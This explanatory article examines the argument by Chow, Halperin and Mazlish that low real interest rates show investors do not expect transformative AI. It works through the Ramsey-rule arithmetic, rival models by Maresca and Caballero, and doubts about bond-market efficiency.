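# Real interest rates and whether markets expect transformative AI

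## The argument and its arithmetic

The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation. If a deposit pays 5% and prices rise by 3% over the year, the depositor can buy about 2% more at the end, so the real rate is about 2%. Economists hold that this rate depends partly on what people expect of the future. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years, or doubts she will be alive, has less reason to save, and when people save less, real rates rise. In January 2023 three researchers applied this idea to artificial intelligence. They argued that long-term real interest rates would be far higher than they were if investors expected AI to multiply economic growth or wipe out humanity within about thirty years. So either investors think such AI is a long way off, or they are making a very large mistake.

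Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish published the argument as *AGI and the EMH* on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, on 10 January 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at or above human level on all tasks. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. The three turned the essay into an academic paper later that year, when Chow was at Stanford, Halperin at MIT and Mazlish at Oxford. Halperin is now an assistant professor of economics at the University of Virginia.

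The paper was titled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* in November 2023 and *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* by December 2024. The newest version dates from June 2026. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, cites that version as "Chow et al. (2026)" in its July 2026 revision. The numerical model described below comes from the original essay.

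### How a bond measures the real rate

An ordinary government bond promises fixed sums of money, so its yield mixes the real interest rate with a guess about inflation. To get at the real rate, an economist has to subtract expected inflation, which nobody observes directly. An inflation-linked bond removes the need to guess. In the United States these bonds go by the name TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), and the Treasury has issued them since 1997. Both the interest and the final repayment adjust with consumer prices, as Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*

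Suppose an investor pays $1,000 for a thirty-year inflation-indexed Treasury bond with 1.6% yearly interest. If prices rise by 3% in the first year, the principal becomes $1,030 and the interest is 1.6% of that. If prices double over the thirty years, the Treasury repays $2,000 at maturity. The investor earns about 1.6% a year above inflation, whatever inflation turns out to be. This yield, set when she buys the bond, is the thirty-year real interest rate.

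The measure has flaws. Buyers may want extra yield because future real rates are uncertain or because these bonds are harder to sell quickly than ordinary ones. US bonds also protect the holder against deflation, which slightly distorts the yield. Chow and colleagues judge these distortions "plausibly not too large". That seems fair for an effect of several percentage points, but less so for an effect of a fraction of a point.

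### The premises

The authors define transformative AI as AI that changes the course of humanity at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They divide it into aligned AI, which causes world output to grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction. The 30% figure follows the researcher Tom Davidson's definition of "explosive growth" and is about ten times the pace of recent decades. An economy growing that fast doubles in under three years.

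The argument then runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI would bring either explosive growth or extinction.
2. If investors saw a substantial chance of either one within the life of a long-term bond, the real yield on that bond would be much higher than it would otherwise be.
3. Long-term real yields are low.
4. So investors, taken together, do not see a substantial chance of transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years.

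The conclusion to draw from the fourth statement depends on how much one trusts bond prices. A reader who thinks they usually reflect the available information should conclude that transformative AI is probably decades away. Anyone still convinced that it is near must accept that investors are badly wrong, in which case real rates are too low and one can make money by borrowing now or betting that rates will rise.

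The first premise is closer to a definition than to a forecast. AI that raised growth to 5% a year would be astonishing but would fall under neither case. Halperin acknowledged this limit in an interview recorded in March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He said that 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates, and that he uses them to rule out the extreme scenario over a short horizon.

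The step from 2 and 3 to 4 also has a gap. The second premise compares yields with what they would be without AI, which nobody can observe. Ageing populations, government debt and central banks all move real rates. The argument therefore works only if AI's effect would be large enough to outweigh everything else, and the size of that effect has to be calculated.

### The Ramsey rule

The starting point is a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

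r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is time discounting, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ (sigma) is the strength of consumption smoothing, the wish to spread spending evenly over time. The 2023 paper uses σ for the inverse of this quantity, so it divides g by σ.

The formula comes from one household's decision about one dollar. The household spends C₀ this year and will spend C₁ next year. Write u′(C) for the extra satisfaction that one more dollar of spending brings to someone who already spends C. If the household lends a dollar now, it gives up u′(C₀). Next year it gets back 1 + r dollars, each worth u′(C₁), and it marks that satisfaction down by a factor of 1 + ρ because it comes later. If the gain exceeds the loss the household will lend more, and if it falls short the household will lend less or borrow. The interest rate settles where the two are equal:

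u′(C₀) = (1 + r) · u′(C₁) / (1 + ρ)

An extra dollar means less to the rich than to the poor. A common way to write this is u′(C) = C^(−σ). With σ = 1, doubling someone's spending halves the worth of an extra dollar to them; with σ = 2 it cuts it to a quarter. If spending grows at the rate g, then u′(C₀)/u′(C₁) is (1 + g)^σ, and the condition becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ

For small rates this is very nearly r = ρ + σg.

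Growth raises r through the second term. People who expect to be richer next year want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less and try to borrow. Every loan needs a lender, so the rate rises until enough people are willing to lend. Chow and colleagues take ρ = 0.01 and σ = 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The result depends heavily on σ. The paper mentions estimates that run from 0.5 to 5 in the essay's notation. At 0.5, the same jump in growth would add 14 percentage points instead of 28, which is still a very large increase.

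Extinction risk works through the first term, time discounting, which in this argument includes the probability of death. The paper's example is a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and who otherwise expects the same income as now. If she borrows $10 at a zero real rate, she expects to repay only $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be there to collect. She will want to keep borrowing until the rate reaches 100%, when she would repay $20 on a $10 loan if she survives, or $10 on average.

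Interest rates are useful for this purpose mainly because the prospect of explosive growth and the prospect of extinction both push them in the same direction. Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while explosive growth would raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, so even the direction of the effect is unclear.

### What rates were

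Against these figures the essay set the rates of the time. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over that year and had been below zero as late as March. The US 10-year rate also stood at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, a rate that over fifty years turns £100 of purchasing power into about £30. Nowhere in the authors' data on inflation-linked bonds, which for Britain begin in 1985, had a real rate gone above 5%. (US real rates have risen a good deal since the essay appeared.)

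The 31% figure assumes that explosive growth begins at once and that investors are certain of it, which no one proposes. Uncertainty changes the figure by much more than one might guess, so the gap between 31% and 1.6% is not the size of the puzzle.

### The model with uncertainty

When the future is uncertain, a bond's price depends on the average, over all possible futures, of what a dollar would be worth to people when the bond pays out. Poor futures weigh most in that average because an extra dollar matters most to people in them. Suppose growth over the next thirty years is equally likely to be 2% or 30% a year. If it is 30%, people end up about 2,600 times richer, and one more dollar is worth next to nothing to them. The bond's price today is therefore about half what it would be if 2% growth were certain. Spread over thirty years, that halving raises the yield from 3% to about 5.4%,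 whereas putting the average growth rate of 16% into the Ramsey rule would give a real rate of 17%.

Chow and colleagues built this into a small model that anyone could adjust in a spreadsheet. For the timing of AI they used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation the human brain performs and extended past trends in computing power to see when machines would reach that level. Her 2022 forecast, once smoothed, gives a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. In the model, growth is 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% probability that the AI is unaligned and everybody dies. That figure was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has since closed. In the other 85% of cases, growth jumps to 30% a year and stays there. As before, ρ is 0.01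 and σ is 1.

With no chance of transformative AI, the model's real rate is 2.8%. With Cotra's probabilities, the 30-year rate is 5.9%, about three points higher. Shorter timelines raise it more. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027, with the same yearly odds from then on, adds 13.0 points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance by 2032 on the same terms adds 6.5. Raising the share of AI that is unaligned from 0% to 100% only increases the rate from 5.8% to 6.3%. Adding a 20% chance that the economy stops growing altogether by 2053 cuts the effect of Cotra's timelines by about a third, to 2.1 points.

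The 2.8% is well above the 1.6% that US bonds paid. The authors attribute this to the model's simplicity, such as its lack of precautionary saving, and ask readers to look at the difference AI makes to the rate rather than at its level. On that basis, markets could have priced in Cotra's odds at the end of 2022 only if the 30-year rate without AI would have been about −1.5%. This is very low, but the British bond had recently yielded even less. The rate without AI would have had to be about −5% for the ten-year timelines and an absurd −11% for the five-year timelines. The essay's claim that investors were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years is thus much better supported than its claim about Cotra's.

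### A shortcut

Most of the model fits into one line. The derivation and the checks that follow are this reference's own arithmetic, not the authors'.

Take a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in T years. Without AI its yield is r, so its price today is e^(−rT). Now let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives within those T years, and suppose that the bond is worth nothing if it does, either because nobody is alive or because everyone is so rich that a dollar makes no difference. The bond keeps its old value in the remaining share of futures, 1 − p, so its price falls to (1 − p)e^(−rT). The yield that matches this price is r − ln(1 − p)/T. Hence

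extra yield ≈ −ln(1 − p) / T

For a thirty-year bond, p = 20% adds 0.7 percentage points to the yield and p = 50% adds 2.3. Conversely, one extra percentage point of yield corresponds to p = 26%.

Andrews and Farboodi derive a more general version. They assume a random date after which asset payoffs no longer matter, and in their equation a bond's yield rises with the probability that this date comes before the bond pays. The price is the same whether the date marks a catastrophe or the start of unlimited abundance, which is why the unaligned share matters so little in the essay's model.

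The table compares the shortcut with the essay's results. It includes two milder cases in which the authors scaled down Cotra's odds. The chances in the second column are calculated from the authors' yearly odds.

| Odds of transformative AI | Chance within 30 years | Extra yield, shortcut | Extra yield, essay's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 16% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 31% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
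| Cotra's forecast | 63% | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032, same yearly odds after | 87.5% | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027, same yearly odds after | 98% | 13.9 | 13.0 |

The shortcut gives slightly high rates because aligned AI takes time to make a bond worthless. If it arrives in the twenty-eighth year, people are perhaps twice as rich when the bond pays, and they still have some use for the money. Extinction makes the bond worthless immediately, so with all AI unaligned the shortcut gives 6.2% (2.8 plus 3.4), close to the essay's 6.3%.

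The 13 points in the last row, the most striking number in the essay, come from assuming both a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years and the same odds, about 13% a year, for another twenty-five years. Together these leave a chance of under 2% of reaching 2052 without it. Suppose instead that someone gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 and thinks that, if it has not come by then, the approach has failed and it will not come for decades. For her p is 50%, and the thirty-year yield should be only 2.3 points higher. If she gives it a 3% chance each year after 2027, the yield should be 4.9 points higher. Such views are not eccentric, since anyone who thinks that progress depends on a rapid build-up of computing power that cannot last will put much of the probability in the near future and less later.

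The argument still applies to very short timelines, because there are shorter bonds. For a ten-year bond, the shortcut implies that a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, and no chance afterwards, raises the real rate by 6.9 percentage points. If all AI is aligned, this is too high, because growth has only five to ten years to run before the bond matures. Correcting for that lowers the figure to about 5.5 points. The US ten-year real rate is 1.6%, so if markets expected this, the rate without AI would have to be between −4% and −5%.

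## Would expecting transformative AI raise real interest rates?

### Human-level AI without explosive growth

An investor can believe that AI will soon match people at every kind of thinking and still expect the economy to grow at 4% a year. Low real interest rates are consistent with this view, because human-level AI need not bring explosive growth or extinction.

The usual reason for expecting less growth is bottlenecks. Suppose AI takes over half of the economy's work at no cost, the displaced workers move to the other half, and the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Output doubles, then stops rising until AI can do more of the remaining work. Spread over twenty years, the doubling adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) contains a similar model. As long as some essential tasks need human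 thought, workers crowd into those tasks and earn high wages, and the tasks limit how much AI can add to output. Growth is likely to accelerate only when production no longer depends on human thought.

Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 64% of European economists thought AI would raise world growth to between 4% and 6% over the next decade, though many of them added that they expected a smaller increase. The other 36% expected no change. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) shows that estimates of AI's effect on productivity still ranged from modest to transformative. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), Halperin discussed the gap between AI's strong test results and its limited economic effects. In his Mercatus Center interview, he called a repeat of the late-1990s dot-com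 boom "totally plausible", with AI companies growing very fast while the economy stays far below 30% growth.

A milder boom should still raise rates somewhat. If growth rises from 2% to 5% after ten years and stays there, it averages 4% over thirty years. Under the Ramsey rule, this raises the thirty-year rate by two percentage points with σ = 1 and by one point with σ = 0.5. But the US thirty-year real rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, and the authors themselves attribute that to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

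### Interest rates and growth in the data

To test whether higher growth expectations go with higher real rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish in their original essay compared year-end yields on inflation-linked bonds with average growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Their data began in 1999 for the United States, 1985 for Britain, 1995 for Australia and 1991 for Canada. Higher yields were followed by faster growth. Based on their fitted line, the US ten-year yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would predict growth of 2.6% a year, and the British yield of −0.2% would predict 0.7%.

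The graph has far fewer independent observations than dots. The American data contain only two non-overlapping decades, and growth in the four countries moves together. Populations also aged over the period, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates. The paper acknowledges these limitations and reports no formal tests on these data.

Chow and colleagues' 2023 paper has a better test, which compares ten-year growth forecasts with ten-year real interest rates. The forecasts cover 89 countries and come from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. Chow and colleagues measured real rates from inflation-linked bonds where these exist, and otherwise by subtracting the firm's ten-year inflation forecasts from the yield on ordinary bonds. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based mostly on the price of insurance against government default. The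 table shows how many percentage points higher the real rate is when expected growth is one point higher.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds: GDP growth | Inflation-linked bonds: consumption growth | Ordinary bonds: GDP growth | Ordinary bonds: consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
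| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Every estimate is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. The authors trust the estimates based on changes more than those based on levels, and the twelve based on changes average 0.53. This number is σ in the Ramsey rule, so the data suggest about half the value assumed in the essay.

Recalculating the essay's model with σ = 0.5 reduces the effect of Cotra's timelines on real interest rates from about 3 percentage points to about 2.4. The reduction is modest because thirty-year bonds still lose most of their value in futures where growth explodes early.

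A more serious weakness is that the sample excludes cases in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, whereas explosive growth means a jump of 28 points. Expected growth also explains no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, name two other sources, risk and "pure discounting". These results show the direction in which growth expectations move real rates, but they don't let a reader infer investors' expectations from an ordinary change in rates.

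These results also do not prove that growth expectations cause the higher rates. The November 2023 version of *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* describes a test of this using announcements of new patents, which should change expected growth for reasons unconnected with the bond market. It gives no estimates from the test, only the words "In progress". By December 2024, the paper's abstract stated that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates.

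### Why earlier studies disagreed

Andrews and Farboodi list five earlier studies, dated between 2013 and 2024, in which the link between growth and real rates was modest or negative. One of them, by Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing, covers 1311 to 2022.

Chow and colleagues reply that most such work measures real rates badly. Inflation-linked bonds are recent, so historians of interest rates start from ordinary bonds and estimate expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, this method would have overstated expected inflation by one percentage point, because US prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year but professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the next. Default risk also distorts the estimates. Schmelzing's estimates of real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders had good reason to fear that governments would not repay.

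The relationship between growth and interest rates also depends on the time horizon. When a central bank raises rates, the economy slows for a year or two, so short-term rates and growth can move in opposite directions even if higher long-term growth raises long-term rates.

This reply is good but incomplete. Random errors in measuring the real rate would obscure a positive link with growth, but they could turn it negative only if they were correlated with growth. Errors from default risk may well be, because governments became safer borrowers over the centuries as growth sped up. The reply also discounts the longest records, which leaves only a few decades of cleaner data. The disagreement over ordinary variations in growth therefore remains unresolved, although the link would have to be very weak for rates to stay low with 30% growth.

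### Mortality and saving

Nobody has a comparable record of how the probability of extinction has changed, so Chow and colleagues instead study people who learn that their lives will be longer or shorter than they thought.

In Malawi, a new AIDS therapy reached some places earlier than others. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler found that where it raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, researchers gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. Huntington's disease is an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to around 60. A third study found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

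All three fit the theory, but none measures an interest rate. College is also an unusual form of saving, because illness shortens the career in which a degree pays off. In one respect, extinction should discourage saving more than an early death does, because it would leave no one to inherit the money.

The evidence on threats to everyone at once is much weaker. The 2023 essay reported that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but its authors' paper later that year described most of the same literature as finding that they saved more. Nuclear war is also a poor model for extinction, because it would leave survivors who needed their savings.

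### Uncertainty

People save more when the future becomes less certain, and this precautionary saving lowers interest rates. If growth follows a bell curve (strictly, if consumption is lognormal), the Ramsey rule gains a third term. In the notation used here, the paper's formula is

r = ρ + σg − ½σ² · Var

where Var is the variance of growth. For ordinary fluctuations the new term is tiny. With σ = 1 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it takes 0.02 points off a one-year rate.

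Uncertainty about the growth rate over decades has a larger effect, because each year's error adds to the last. Andrews and Farboodi's version of the formula multiplies the variance term by the number of years. For example, an investor who was confident of 2% growth for thirty years might hear news about AI that raises her average forecast to 4%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The higher average adds 2 points to the thirty-year rate and the uncertainty subtracts 2.4, so the rate falls slightly.

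This requires quite a gloomy forecast, though. Hers includes a one-in-six chance that incomes will shrink over the thirty years. Chow and colleagues point out that news which makes people richer in some futures and poorer in none always raises the real rate, however uncertain it is. So precautionary saving can defeat the argument only if AI might leave people alive but poorer.

The paper's two cases exclude that possibility, but a war fought with AI weapons could bring it about, as could a lasting loss of wages and political power. Suppose an investor sees a 20% chance of transformative AI as the paper defines it. By the shortcut given earlier, this adds 0.7 percentage points to the yield on a thirty-year bond. Suppose the investor also sees a 20% chance of a disaster that halves what people can spend. With σ = 1, a dollar from the bond would be worth twice as much to them after the disaster.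 The two effects cancel exactly, so the yield does not change.

This seems to be the most damaging objection for someone who fears AI but does not expect it to kill everyone. It is weaker against very short timelines with a high chance of explosive growth or extinction, because the disaster would have to be both likely and severe to offset them.

### New goods and relative consumption

The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to people as they grow richer. Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist, showed in 2023 that this need not hold if growth brings new products. A rich person in 1900 could buy more carriages and servants, but not antibiotics. If AI makes it possible to buy twenty more years of healthy life, a dollar might be worth more in 2050 than it is today, even to a much richer person.

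In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a January 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Nicholas Decker concluded that AGI could bring falling rates and high saving. His example was television, which has become cheaper and better. If goods improve greatly while their prices stay the same, he argued, people will get more from a dollar later, so they will want to save.

Chow and colleagues accept that rates would not respond to aligned AI if new goods kept the value of extra spending high, but they say extinction risk would still raise rates. Past growth also brought new goods, from cars to vaccines, and the positive link in the survey data already includes whatever effect people expected these to have. The objection succeeds only if AI creates new wants much faster, relative to growth, than earlier technology did. Medicine that greatly extends life is the most plausible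 example, but nobody knows how to estimate its probability.

Concern about relative consumption has a similar effect. If people care only about how their spending compares with the average, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The paper concedes this extreme case too. If people also care at all about their absolute level of consumption, 30% growth still raises rates, but by less.

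### Saving in the face of extinction

Another objection is that people would not behave as the theory requires. Someone who thinks humanity may die out could still keep saving, reasoning that her plans only matter if it survives.

The analogy is imperfect because only the final result of a card game counts, whereas people enjoy this year's spending whether or not the world ends next year. A lower chance of survival is therefore a reason to spend more now. But people may not think this way, and those who do may prefer to keep money in reserve to protect themselves.

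An investor who shares the essay's odds but ignores the futures in which everyone dies would put the chance of transformative AI within thirty years at 59% instead of 63%. The shortcut then adds 3.0 percentage points to the yield instead of 3.4. For an investor who thinks AI will almost certainly be unaligned, ignoring those futures removes nearly all of the effect on rates.

### Unequal gains

The argument so far assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If only a few people expect to become rich, the rest have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues replied in 2023 that asset prices reflect investors' views roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the few who expect fortunes would dominate the market. They also argued that the whole economy could not grow by 30% without widespread benefits.

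Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has since built two models of unequal gains, with opposite results. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents the first. In this model, AI replaces all human workers when it arrives, and their income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns at that moment. In the main case, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the AI labour. The total is fixed, so households compete for it by saving as much as they can, and their efforts cancel out.

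In the model, all this saving lowers the return that capital earns in production but raises interest rates, because capital gives its owner a claim on AI labour and a bond does not. Suppose there is a 3% chance that AI arrives in the coming year, and that each dollar of capital would then bring a claim worth three dollars. The expected value of that claim is 9 cents, so if capital also earns 2% in production, nobody will lend at much less than 11%. Maresca finds one-year rates of 10% to 16%, against about 3% without the race, using timelines based on Cotra and on the forecasting site Metaculus and assuming growth of 30% after AI arrives. If bonds counted as wealth in the race, lenders would not need this compensation, and rates should fall along with capital's return in production.

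Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* reproduces the abstract of Maresca's second paper, from 2026. In that paper, the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity.

The difference lies in who buys the bonds. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards households that own risky assets, while the households whose purchases set the price of safe bonds may lose wages and gain little from AI shares. The growth rate in the Ramsey rule must then be that of the bond buyers' consumption. If they expect it to fall by 1% a year, then with ρ = 1% and σ = 1 the real rate is zero, whatever happens in the rest of the economy.

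| | Maresca's 2025 model | Maresca's 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with AI | 30% | 11% |
| Who gains from automation | Owners of capital, by wealth when AI arrives | Households that invest in risky assets |
| What sets the rate on safe bonds | Lenders give up a claim on AI labour | Bond buyers expect to gain little or lose wages |
| Resulting interest rate | 10–16% for one year | Near zero |

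Expecting transformative AI would still raise real interest rates if the future winners could borrow freely. They would borrow from worried workers at almost no interest and spend the money now, pushing the rate back up. Rates would stay low only if something stopped the winners from doing this, such as limits on borrowing or the riskiness of their own gains. *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline in the Real Interest Rate* supports the second possibility with a model in which capital becomes concentrated among fewer shareholders, their consumption becomes more volatile, and real rates decline as a result.

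The second answer depends on how fast the economy grows. At 11% a year, output grows 2.8-fold in ten years, and a tenth of it equals 28% of today's output. At 30% a year, a tenth of output after ten years is more than the whole economy produces today. Even modest taxes and transfers could then make workers far richer than they are now. Bond buyers would keep saving as if they faced poverty only if they expected almost no redistribution. Maresca's second model is therefore a stronger objection to inferring moderate AI growth from interest rates than to using those rates to rule out explosive growth.

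Ricardo Caballero of MIT reaches lower rates without making workers poorer. In the model of Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, AI shifts income to capital owners, who save more as they become wealthier. Once the economy has settled, the interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the capital owners' wealth and θ (theta) is the strength of their wish to hold wealth for its own sake. If θW rises from 1 to 3, the rate falls from half of ρ to a quarter of it. Wages rise in this model, although workers receive a smaller share of total income.

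In Caballero's model, however, the interest rate falls only once the stock of finished capital is large enough. While companies are still building data centres and other capital, their demand for funds raises the rate. The model also describes a move from one stable level of output to a higher one, with no lasting growth at either. It therefore gives a reason why a successful but limited AI boom could end in low rates, but it does not show that rates would stay low if investors expected growth of 30% a year.

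## Do bond prices reflect what investors think about AI?

### The case for market efficiency

Low real rates are evidence about AI only if the people who trade long-term bonds have considered transformative AI and traded on their judgement. Chow and colleagues think this is a reasonable starting assumption. Under the efficient market hypothesis, traders who learn that a bond is overpriced sell it until they no longer think it is overpriced. The resulting price may turn out to be wrong, but nobody can tell beforehand whether it is too high or too low.

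The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that nobody can test whether prices reflect available information without also assuming a theory of what the right price is, and that theory may be wrong. If transformative AI is near and rates are low, investors could be mistaken, or the model that predicts high rates could be wrong.

The essay gives two examples of impressive foresight by investors. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the company responsible, judging by share prices, before any definitive information was public. In 1954, after news of hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose 461% while those of other metal producers stayed flat. Armen Alchian, an economist at the defence research institute RAND, correctly concluded that the bomb contained lithium, but his superiors suppressed his paper.

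Halperin retold the lithium story in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines* and warned against reading too much into a "cutesy" anecdote. In both cases, some people already knew the answer, and their knowledge affected the share prices of a few companies. But nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and a trader who guesses correctly may wait decades to profit.

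The paper's other reason is the size of the potential profit. When yields rise by one percentage point, a bond loses a percentage of its price roughly equal to its duration, the average number of years until it pays. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasuries with an average duration of about four years, so they would lose 12%, or $2.04 trillion, if yields rose by three points. Bonds with more than ten years to run account for 55% of that loss, or about $1.1 trillion, which the paper rounds down to $1 trillion. But this is the total loss to bondholders, not what any one trader could earn. To earn a tenth of it, a trader would have to bet against a tenth of those long bonds.

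### The bet and the loan

Anyone who thinks investors are wrong can bet that rates will rise. The simplest way is to sell bonds short, which means borrowing a bond, selling it, and hoping to buy it back later for less. By the essay's rule of thumb, a fund of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose 60% if rates rose three percentage points. The exact loss would be nearer 45%, because each further rise in yields lowers the price by less. A fund that bets against ordinary long-term Treasuries with threefold leverage would gain 162%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already written publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds.

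The authors stress that the trade is risky. Rates could fall before they rise, forcing the trader to close the position at a loss. Unaligned AI could also kill everyone before other investors notice anything.

Their second piece of advice, to save less or borrow at today's fixed rates and spend the money now, avoids that last risk. The borrower expects repayment to be a small burden even if rates never rise. A philanthropist could use such a loan to fund AI safety research.

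### Why not look at share prices?

In an appendix to the essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue against using AI companies' share prices instead of bond prices to gauge investors' expectations. Extinction would make shares worthless, and the companies that build transformative AI might not keep the profits. OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and a government might nationalise the technology. The winning company might also not be publicly traded.

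Even with aligned AI and secure profits, faster growth could lower share prices. If a company's yearly dividend D grows forever at the same rate g as the economy, its shares are worth

P = D / (r − g)

Under the Ramsey rule, r − g equals ρ + (σ − 1)g. If σ = 1, growth drops out and does not affect the price. If σ = 2 and ρ = 1%, raising growth from 2% to 4% cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to 20 times, because the interest rate rises by more than growth does. If σ is below 1, as survey data on growth and interest rates suggest, faster growth raises share prices. Chow and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round in their 2023 paper, though their numerical example agrees with the formula. The effect on land and commodity prices is ambiguous for similar reasons. Land and commodities could become very valuable if AI can replace workers but not raw materials, but higher interest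 rates and extinction risk would lower their prices.

One reader replied to the appendix that investors should compare chipmakers with the rest of the stock market. This helps because a higher interest rate affects all shares, so much of its effect cancels out. The reader put Nvidia's rise at about 161% in under a year. But the comparison cannot show whether investors fear extinction, and it cannot easily distinguish investors who expect explosive growth from those who expect a profitable new product.

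Another exchange under the appendix shows how hard these calculations are. A reader calculated that Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment in OpenAI could bring in up to $105 billion, and that this should add $1 trillion to Microsoft's value at ten times revenue. Someone else noted that the multiple applies to yearly revenue, so the estimate was too high if the money would arrive over many years. When Microsoft confirmed the deal, its shares rose about 1%, within their normal daily movement.

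### Do bond traders think about AI?

The most popular objection in the comments on the essay by Chow and colleagues was that bond prices cannot reflect an AI forecast if nobody in the bond market has made one. Prices predict company profits well because analysts spend their careers studying companies. The commenter believed that, with few exceptions, traders had never estimated the probability of transformative AI, and that those who had were trading with too little money to affect prices.

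Others replied that ignoring an important probability is just as costly as getting it wrong, so somebody has a reason to look into it. AI was not obscure, and one reader said that many people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. But another pointed out that Jane Street does not make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off, and an employee who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. One commenter thought that some investors probably have a view on AI over five or ten years, but that almost none try to forecast thirty years ahead. If so, low rates are better evidence against transformative AI within a decade than against it by 2050.

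Ignorance has become a weaker explanation since then. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Halperin said that more people in finance were thinking about these ideas by 2025 than two or three years earlier, when very few were. Yet the average ten-year growth forecast of investment banks and consultancies had hardly changed.

The objection about money is harder to answer. Suppose investors with 1% of the wealth in the bond market see a 50% chance of transformative AI within thirty years, and all other investors see no chance. If the price reflects a wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, as assumed in the essay's discussion of inequality, the market's probability is 0.5%. This adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the thirty-year yield, by the shortcut given earlier. If the first group held 10% of the wealth, the increase would be 0.17 points.

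In the podcast, Halperin said instead that prices follow the marginal trader, the person just undecided between buying and selling, and that this person is probably better informed than average. That would be right if investors who expect transformative AI could bet as much as they liked, but they run out of money, or of willingness to risk it, while less convinced investors take the other side. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin inspired the essay, now runs a hedge fund built on his expectations about AI, and he too expects interest rates to rise eventually. Halperin put the fund at about $1.5 billion in 2025, less than 0.01% of the $17 trillion in the essay's estimate.

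Halperin also accepted that prices are less reliable over long horizons. Four years before a US presidential election, prediction markets often overstate the chances of implausible candidates, because correcting the odds would mean tying up money for four years to earn a small profit. Betting against a thirty-year bond has the same drawback, and the investor also doesn't know when the bet might pay off.

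### A bet that pays too late

Someone who believes in transformative AI may have no reason to make the bet, even with unlimited money. Imagine a contract that pays $100 the day after such AI arrives. By then its owner is either dead or so rich that $100 means nothing to her, so the contract is worthless. Nobody should want to buy it from her the day before, or the day before that, and so on back to the present. A bet on rising rates has a similar flaw if rates rise only when AI arrives, so a believer would do better to spend the money now, on a long holiday for example.

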